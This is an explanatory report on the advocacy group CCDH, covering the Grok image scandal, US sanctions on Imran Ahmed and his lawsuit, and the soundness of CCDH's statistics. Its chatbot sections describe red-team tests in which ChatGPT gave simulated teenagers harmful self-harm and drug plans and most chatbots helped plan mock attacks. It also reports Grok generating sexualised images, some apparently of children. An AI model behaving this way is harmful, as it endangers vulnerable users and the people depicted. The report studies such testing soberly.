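Under the EU law, X should have assessed the risk before releasing the feature, as large platforms must whenever a new function is likely to have a critical effect on the risks they create. The Commission opened proceedings on 26 January, in part to find out whether X had sent it such an assessment for Grok. This duty suits AI products because a regulator can establish a breach without first proving that a particular image was illegal.

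The first practical result was that X restricted Grok's image tools. On 9 January it limited image generation in public replies to paying users, and on 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters could still get sexualised images from Grok in early February. Ofcom's investigation probably added to the pressure on X, but Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, and California's attorney general was also investigating. X also announced the second set of restrictions before the Commission opened its case.

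### The objection from civil liberties

Critics of these laws worry, as opponents of California's SB 771 did, that platforms will remove too much. The Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill also took evidence from Silkie Carlo, who runs the British civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch. Her group campaigned against the proposed duties on lawful content, arguing that whatever is legal to say offline should be legal online.

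Dropping those duties met part of the objection. But companies must still treat a post as illegal if they have "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is, and they make that judgement without a court, often using automated tools. Adults must also now prove their age to see some lawful material.

Ahmed replied in his PoliticsHome article, "Nothing in the Act requires the removal of lawful speech," and added that the largest platforms have to assess how their decisions affect free expression. This is broadly right about what the Act demands for adults, largely because ministers rejected his own proposal. In 2022 he wanted the Act to cover misinformation as lawful but harmful content and to let Ofcom require automated moderation of lawful posts.

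He also called X hypocritical for championing free speech after suing CCDH over its research. That charge may be fair, but it doesn't apply to Carlo's group, which raises the same objection as X and has sued nobody.

Ahmed made a better argument in 2021, when he told the joint committee that a black footballer does not have free speech if a hundred racists attack him every time he posts. Abuse does drive people off platforms, so leaving everything up also reduces speech. This argument supports action against harassment much more than it supports rules on misinformation, which may mislead readers without silencing anyone.

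### Washington's objection

American officials also object that European rules may limit what Americans can say. Platforms tend to write one set of rules for the whole world, so a change made to satisfy Brussels can affect a post in Ohio. Public's *US To Deny Visas To Foreign Officials Who Try To Censor* quotes Darren Beattie, a State Department official, as saying that these "spillover effects" were his main concern.

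The best evidence for this is a letter that Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, sent to Elon Musk in August 2024. Musk was about to interview Donald Trump live on X, and Breton reminded him of X's duties under the Digital Services Act. The Commission said it had not approved the letter's wording or timing. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, has since insisted that the law has "absolutely no extraterritorial reach" (Hussein, 2025, *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms to censor American*). That fairly describes the law's formal scope, but it does not answer Beattie's point about how companies behave.

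The pressure on Ahmed himself began in Congress. In August 2023, Jim Jordan demanded records of CCDH's communications with the executive branch and social media companies, along with details of its grants and staff. He wanted to know whether the government had "coerced and colluded with" companies to censor speech. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private campaigners, so CCDH was free to ask Facebook to remove posts. A constitutional problem would arise if officials had used CCDH to suppress speech that they could not suppress themselves.

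Ahmed's evidence in London gives Jordan's question some basis. He said CCDH had sent its first private report to the British and American governments in 2020. He also said he was "very proud" that his organisation had driven the removal of 47 accounts belonging to 12 prominent opponents of vaccines, the subjects of its report *The Disinformation Dozen*. President Biden had used that report to attack Facebook. This shows that CCDH had influence, but not that officials threatened Facebook through it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a wider challenge to the Biden administration's contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the contacts were lawful.

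### The sanction

On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on Ahmed, Breton and three other Europeans. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of "organized efforts to coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress American viewpoints". According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals for alleged online censorship* (2025), the department relied on a power to exclude foreigners whose entry could have serious foreign policy consequences. The underlying policy, which dated from May, covered foreigners who demand that American platforms adopt global moderation rules, according to the Project's *DOS announces new visa restriction policy for foreign nationals who censor Americans* (2025).

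Sarah Rogers, the under secretary for public diplomacy, made the case against Ahmed in a post that Legal Insurrection's *State Dept. Bars Five Europeans for ‘Extraterritorial Censorship of Americans’* (2025) reproduced. She called him a "key collaborator" in a Biden administration effort to turn the government against American citizens. She cited *The Disinformation Dozen*, whose subjects included Robert F. Kennedy Jr., by then the health secretary. She also cited the leaked documents, which listed "kill Musk's Twitter" as another priority, and CCDH's support for the British and EU laws.

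Much of this accurately describes what CCDH did. It wanted platforms to remove those 12 people, and it supports both laws. But "coerce" is a poor word, because CCDH cannot fine or block a platform, and asking a legislature for a law is ordinary lobbying, even when the law is bad. The accusation that Ahmed collaborated in a government effort against citizens is more serious, and Rogers's post contained no evidence of it beyond the report itself.

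The European Union and several member states condemned the bans, according to SpaceDaily. Ahmed had more at stake than someone living in Europe because he had been a permanent resident of the United States since March 2024, and Rubio said in his statement that the government could also begin deporting some of the people it had named.

### The lawsuit

Ahmed sued Rubio and other officials in New York on 24 December. Shortly after midnight, Judge Vernon Broderick temporarily barred the government from arresting or detaining him, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025). The order did not decide who was right.

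Ahmed mainly claimed that the government was punishing him for speech, in violation of the First Amendment. He also argued that "foreign policy consequences" is too vague a standard, and that officials had ignored limits in the immigration statute. The statute generally bars the government from deporting people over lawful statements or beliefs, unless the secretary of state personally determines that their presence would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest.

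The case then went to Judge Loretta Preska. In January she told both sides to be ready to address whether she had jurisdiction and what steps the government had taken towards removing him, according to the docket entry quoted by Inner City Press (2026). Broderick's order stayed in force.

On 8 September 2026 Preska dismissed the suit. She said that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction over his constitutional claims (Singh and Raymond, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*, 2026). She was probably following a July decision in which the federal appeals court for New York held that a trial court had no jurisdiction to order the release of Mohsen Mahdawi, a pro-Palestinian student whom the government also wants to deport on foreign policy grounds (ABC News, *Appeals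 court reverses decision that released pro-Palestinian student Mohsen Mahdawi*, 2026).

Such rulings rest on the view that Congress wanted challenges to deportation to go through the immigration courts first and reach a federal appeals court only at the end. Ahmed could therefore spend months in detention before any judge with the power to rule on his First Amendment claim heard it.

Preska was plainly uneasy about the government's position. In her order, as quoted by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), she wrote that Rubio had acted "without a hint of irony" in deciding that deporting Ahmed for his advocacy was necessary to protect freedom of expression. CCDH correctly says that she did not reject Ahmed's claims, but she did not uphold them either. Ahmed said in his response that detaining him would be unlawful, but no court has yet found that.

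Preska left the order blocking Ahmed's arrest in place for five business days, until 15 September, so that he could appeal. CCDH said it had asked her to extend it. It is unclear whether she did, but Ahmed was still campaigning in public on 5 October, when he testified to the New York City Council.

Two other cases could affect Ahmed. In March 2026 a coalition of technology researchers challenged the wider policy of excluding and deporting foreigners who work on disinformation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). In July a federal judge blocked the government from enforcing that policy, apparently in the same case. Ahmed cannot safely rely on that decision, because Singh and Raymond reported in September that Preska's ruling opened the way to Ahmed's detention. In the other case, Mahmoud Khalil, a former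 Columbia University student, asked the Supreme Court in October to decide whether trial courts can hear constitutional challenges to immigration detention, according to Law360's *Khalil Asks Justices To Review His Right To Habeas*. If the court takes the case and rules for Khalil, Ahmed could challenge an arrest in a trial court straight away.

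## How have lawmakers used CCDH's reports, and how sound are they?

Lawmakers have mostly quoted CCDH's reports at hearings and in letters to companies. It is much harder to find links between the reports and the text of bills or enforcement, where claims get closer scrutiny. The reports are usually good evidence that a platform or chatbot can fail in a particular way, but the percentages that officials tend to quote are weaker evidence of how often it does.

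### Twelve names in Washington

CCDH's most influential report attributed up to 65% of anti-vaccine content on major social networks to twelve people, according to PR Newswire's *Disinformation Dozen* (2021). CCDH released it on 24 March 2021, the day before the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter were due at a House hearing. The report therefore supplied material for a hearing that was already scheduled.

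*Disinformation Dozen The Sequel* (2022), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), records that Mike Doyle, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, asked all three executives at the hearing to "look at it today and get back to us tomorrow". Jerry McNerney, another Democrat, said he was concerned that they would not commit to removing the twelve. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ben Ray Luján sent letters, as did 12 state attorneys general. Senator Mark Warner also sent one about Instagram's algorithm, the subject of a separate CCDH report.

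In July 2021, Klobuchar and Luján introduced the Health Misinformation Act, which would have removed Section 230 protection when a platform's algorithm promoted health misinformation during a public health emergency. Congress did not pass it, and it is unclear how much CCDH influenced the bill.

The White House used the figure that same month. Its *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, July 16, 2021* (2021) shows a reporter reminding Psaki that she had blamed 12 people for 65% of vaccine misinformation on social media. When another reporter asked about the list, she offered to provide the citation and said there was "no secret list". President Biden told reporters that platforms were "killing people". Three days later he said he had meant the 12 people, according to CBS News' *Biden softens comment about Facebook "killing people" because of COVID misinformation*.

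The best lead on whether CCDH's work prompted enforcement is a subpoena from the attorney general of Washington, D.C. In June 2021 the attorney general demanded information on how Facebook's owner enforced its vaccine misinformation rules, and went to court that November when the company withheld details of the accounts involved, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General (2024). The subpoena came three months after CCDH's report, but the timing alone does not show that the report prompted it.

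The companies had also started acting before the report came out. Facebook widened its ban on false vaccine claims on 8 February 2021, as Media Matters noted, and Instagram removed Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s account the same day. Within about a month of CCDH publishing the names, platforms removed 18 accounts belonging to the people named. The report probably influenced whom the companies looked at first under their existing rules.

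### What the 65% measured

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *The Disinformation Dozen* (2021) combines two samples from 1 February to 16 March 2021. For Facebook, researchers collected 483 pieces of linked content from posts in 30 anti-vaccine groups. They attributed a link to the twelve if it featured one of them or came from a website connected to one, then looked up how often users had posted or shared each link across Facebook. For Twitter, they gathered tweets using anti-vaccine phrases, along with tweets about vaccines from known activists. Automated rules tagged any tweet that named one of the twelve or linked to their sites, and researchers checked the results daily.

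| Sample | Total posts and shares | Attributed to the twelve | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 689,404 | 503,896 | 73.1% |
| Twitter | 123,494 | 21,351 | 17.3% |
| Combined | 812,898 | 525,247 | 64.6% |

Facebook accounts for 85% of the items, so the combined figure is mostly a Facebook result. It also depends heavily on where CCDH looked, because people in anti-vaccine groups share links to anti-vaccine websites, and several of the twelve run such websites. A post that made a false claim without a link could not enter the Facebook sample.

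Facebook first objected that CCDH's criteria for choosing posts were unclear, according to WHYY's *Just 12 people are behind most vaccine hoaxes on social media*. In August 2021, Monika Bickert, the company's head of content policy, wrote in *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders* that the twelve people CCDH named were responsible for about 0.05% of all views of vaccine-related content on Facebook. She added that CCDH had not explained how it chose the 30 groups in its sample or why it called the sample representative.

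In *Fact-Checking Facebook's Latest Disinformation Campaign*, Ahmed (2021) answered the second point by repeating that users had shared the content more than 689,000 times, but a large number of shares does not make 483 links representative. His objection to the 0.05% figure was stronger. He wrote that Facebook had apparently counted all vaccine-related posts, which made the figure "completely irrelevant" to the problem of misinformation.

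The two figures have different denominators. CCDH divided by anti-vaccine posts and shares in its sample, while Facebook divided by views of all vaccine content, including official health advice. Comparing them requires assuming that shares and views follow the same pattern. On that assumption, if the twelve accounted for 73% of anti-vaccine views and 0.05% of all vaccine views, anti-vaccine material made up only about 0.07% of all vaccine views (0.05 ÷ 0.73). If it instead made up 1%, the same 0.05% would be only 5% of anti-vaccine views.

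Nobody outside Facebook could tell which figure was closer to the truth, because the company had not published how many people saw vaccine misinformation. Ahmed repeatedly asked for that number. Bickert gave no dates for her figure, and Ahmed argued that Facebook's count missed the twelve's material when other people reposted it.

CCDH's number therefore supports the claim that a few sources dominated the links shared in a set of committed groups. Facebook's number supports the claim that the average user rarely saw content from the twelve. Neither measures how many people refused a vaccine. A leaked Facebook study, as summarised by CCDH, found that 111 people posted half of the vaccine-hesitant content in the most hesitant part of the user population. This is some separate evidence of concentration, but those 111 people may have been sharing material from many sources.

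CCDH and Biden soon repeated the findings without their qualifications. In a statement to a House subcommittee that November, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2021) cited the 65% figure but dropped the "up to" used in its press release. Biden went further, telling reporters that 60% "of all the misinformation" on Facebook came from 12 people, according to The Independent, although CCDH's sample covered only vaccine content.

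CCDH also called removing the worst repeat offenders "the most effective and efficient way" to stop the spread, but its sample could not test that claim. A later study of Facebook's wider removals, in *Science Advances*, found that the amount of anti-vaccine content fell but overall engagement with it did not. Vox's *How Covid misinformation stayed one step ahead of Facebook* (2023) reported that the policies may not have worked. The *Science Advances* study did not look at the twelve separately, but it is a reason to doubt that removing prominent accounts is enough.

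### ChatGPT and the simulated teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) can run its own experiments on chatbots, so it depends less on what a company discloses. For *Fake Friend* (2025), its researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They used each account to enter 20 prompts on one theme: self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, or drugs and alcohol. They then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, the interface that software developers use to reach the model.

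CCDH's researchers labelled a response harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 638 of the 1,200 API responses (53%) harmful.

That percentage does not measure how ChatGPT treated users it had been told were 13, because API requests do not come from a teenager's account. ChatGPT seems to have done worse with the accounts, giving harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts, while the API gave at least one harmful answer to 36. The comparison is uneven, though, because researchers using the accounts could rephrase a request after a refusal.

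The 1,200 responses are also weaker evidence than they appear. If only 36 prompts produced harmful answers, all 638 harmful answers came from 720 attempts (36 × 20), a rate of 89%, and the other 24 prompts produced none in 480 attempts. The model responded to each prompt in nearly the same way every time, so the 53% mostly reflects which 60 prompts CCDH wrote. Ahmed's introduction calls the harmful outputs "reproducible, statistically significant, and easy to elicit". They were reproducible, but CCDH chose the prompts rather than sampling what teenagers ask, and a significance test cannot correct for that.

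The individual failures are still real. PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning, then provided detailed, personalised plans. A few such conversations matter more than the percentage to a regulator asking whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI said it was still refining how the chatbot responds in sensitive situations.

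In October 2025 CCDH reported that it had judged 63 of 120 GPT-5 responses harmful (53%), compared with 52 of 120 from the older GPT-4o (43%), according to Futurism. CCDH blamed a change in training, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). GPT-4o was more likely to refuse outright, whereas GPT-5 tried to give a safe partial answer.

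The explanation is plausible, but the gap is only 11 responses. If the two sets were independent random samples, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. GPT-4o's rate had been ten points higher in August, which shows how much the result depends on the prompts and the version tested. The test gives good reason to doubt that GPT-5 was safer on these subjects, but weaker reason to think it was more dangerous.

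OpenAI replied that CCDH had tested the API, which lacks the ChatGPT app's extra safeguards, and had missed an update made in early October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. OpenAI measured this reduction itself, against its own standard, so the figure is no substitute for rerunning CCDH's prompts.

Ahmed has done much of the work of bringing these results to officials. According to *Media Monitor*, he told the New York City Council that OpenAI's supposedly safer model had produced worse results. CCDH also urged EU regulators to intervene. It is unclear whether any official relied on the findings. Some of the action was already under way. California's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, dated from January 2025, and when OpenAI launched GPT-5, in the same week as *Fake Friend* came out, it said it was developing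 better tests for conversations with people in distress.

### Eight chatbots in ten

CCDH ran the tests for *Killer Apps* with CNN in late 2025 and published the results in March 2026. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks on targets such as schools, politicians and places of worship. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. They counted a response as help if it gave usable information about targets or weapons.

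"Eight in ten" counts the chatbots that helped more than half the time, so one that helped in 55% of cases counts the same as one that helped in all of them. Of the two exceptions, Claude refused in about two thirds of its responses and My AI in just over half, so a slightly worse result for My AI could have changed the headline to nine in ten. Ahmed's shorter version, that eight in ten chatbots helped plan attacks, omits the threshold and the fact that no attack was being planned.

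Google replied that CCDH had tested an older version of Gemini, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the test on later models. Ahmed gave the figure to the New York City Council in October 2026, at a hearing the council had called for other reasons.

The closest thing to an independent check comes from McGill University in Canada. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) ran 420 multi-step attempts to get four companies' chatbots to produce harmful content in six categories taken from a Canadian bill. Overall, 35% of the attempts succeeded. The rate was 2% for Anthropic's Claude through its API and 67% for Google's Gemini app. For ChatGPT, it was 62% through the API and 38% in the app. This fits OpenAI's claim that the app is safer, although the app was mostly running a different model.

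The audit supports CCDH's broader point that safety varies widely between companies and that better results are technically possible. It also shows that a chatbot's ranking can change greatly from one test to another. Meta AI was among the eight chatbots that usually helped CCDH's researchers, but it was among the most resistant in the McGill tests, where it failed in only 5% of attempts. It had a filter that stopped harmful requests before the model could answer. Because the harms and methods were different, this does not prove that Meta fixed the problem CCDH found, but it does mean that lawmakers should not quote the 2025 results as a description of the product today.

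### Three million images

CCDH's estimate for Grok comes from a random sample, which makes it statistically the strongest of the four headline numbers. Grok's account on X posted about 4.62 million images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. CCDH drew 20,000 of them and classified 12,995 as photorealistic sexualised images, including 101 that appeared to show children. The totals follow from simple scaling:

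- All sexualised images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 65%, and 65% of 4.62 million is about 3 million.
- Those depicting children: 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505%, and 0.505% of 4.62 million is about 23,300.

With a random sample this large, the 95% margin of error on the larger total is only about 31,000 images. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so it is much less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

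Classification is a bigger source of uncertainty than sampling. CCDH used an AI system to sort the sample and had people review the images flagged as showing children. If one in 20 of the images it counted as sexualised were misclassified, the total would fall by 150,000, about five times the sampling error. The total of three million is also not a count of illegal images. CCDH's definition of sexualised images included people in underwear or swimwear, and because CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, it could not say how many images showed real people who had not consented.

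*The New York Times* estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. That share, 41%, is lower than CCDH's 65%, but the newspaper counted only women and described its method as conservative. Both estimates are in the millions, and X could settle the question by publishing a count.

CCDH released its estimate of the scandal's scale on 22 January, after Ofcom had opened its investigation and X had announced its restrictions. The European Commission opened its case four days later, but it had already ordered X early that month to preserve documents about Grok. It is unclear whether any regulator relied on the estimate. Ahmed still uses it, most recently in CCDH's response to the dismissal of his own lawsuit in September.

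### X Corp. v. CCDH

X sued CCDH over its methods long before the Grok study. In June 2023 CCDH said that the company, then called Twitter, failed to act on 99% of hate posted by paying subscribers. Its researchers had reported 100 such posts and found 99 still up four days later. This is good evidence that the company ignored those reports, but because the researchers chose the posts, it does not establish a rate for all hate posted by subscribers.

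X sued that July, accusing CCDH of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. Its claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, Nayar explained for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The contract claim was mainly about scraping (the automated collection of posts), which X's terms of service forbid. X also objected to CCDH's use of Brandwatch, the analytics tool CCDH had used to collect tweets for *The Disinformation Dozen*. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that CCDH had published something false.

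Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X Corp.'s suit against CCDH on 25 March 2024, writing that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). X sought damages for lost advertising, but advertisers left because of what CCDH published, not because of how it collected the posts. *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes the Knight Institute's supporting brief, which argued along similar lines that a company should not be able to use a contract claim to recover damages for harm to its reputation.

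The ruling protected CCDH's right to criticise X, but because X had not sued for defamation, Breyer did not need to decide whether the 99% figure was accurate or the sample fair. He also left open how far a platform can forbid researchers to scrape public posts. EFF had asked him to treat X's ban as void because it was contrary to the public interest, but he could dismiss the case without deciding that. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so EFF's claim that the decision "sets precedent" for critics of powerful companies is too strong.

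X appealed in April 2024, and EFF and other groups urged the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to uphold the dismissal. It is unclear whether the court has ruled. Its decision would bind federal trial courts in California, where many of the companies CCDH studies are based.
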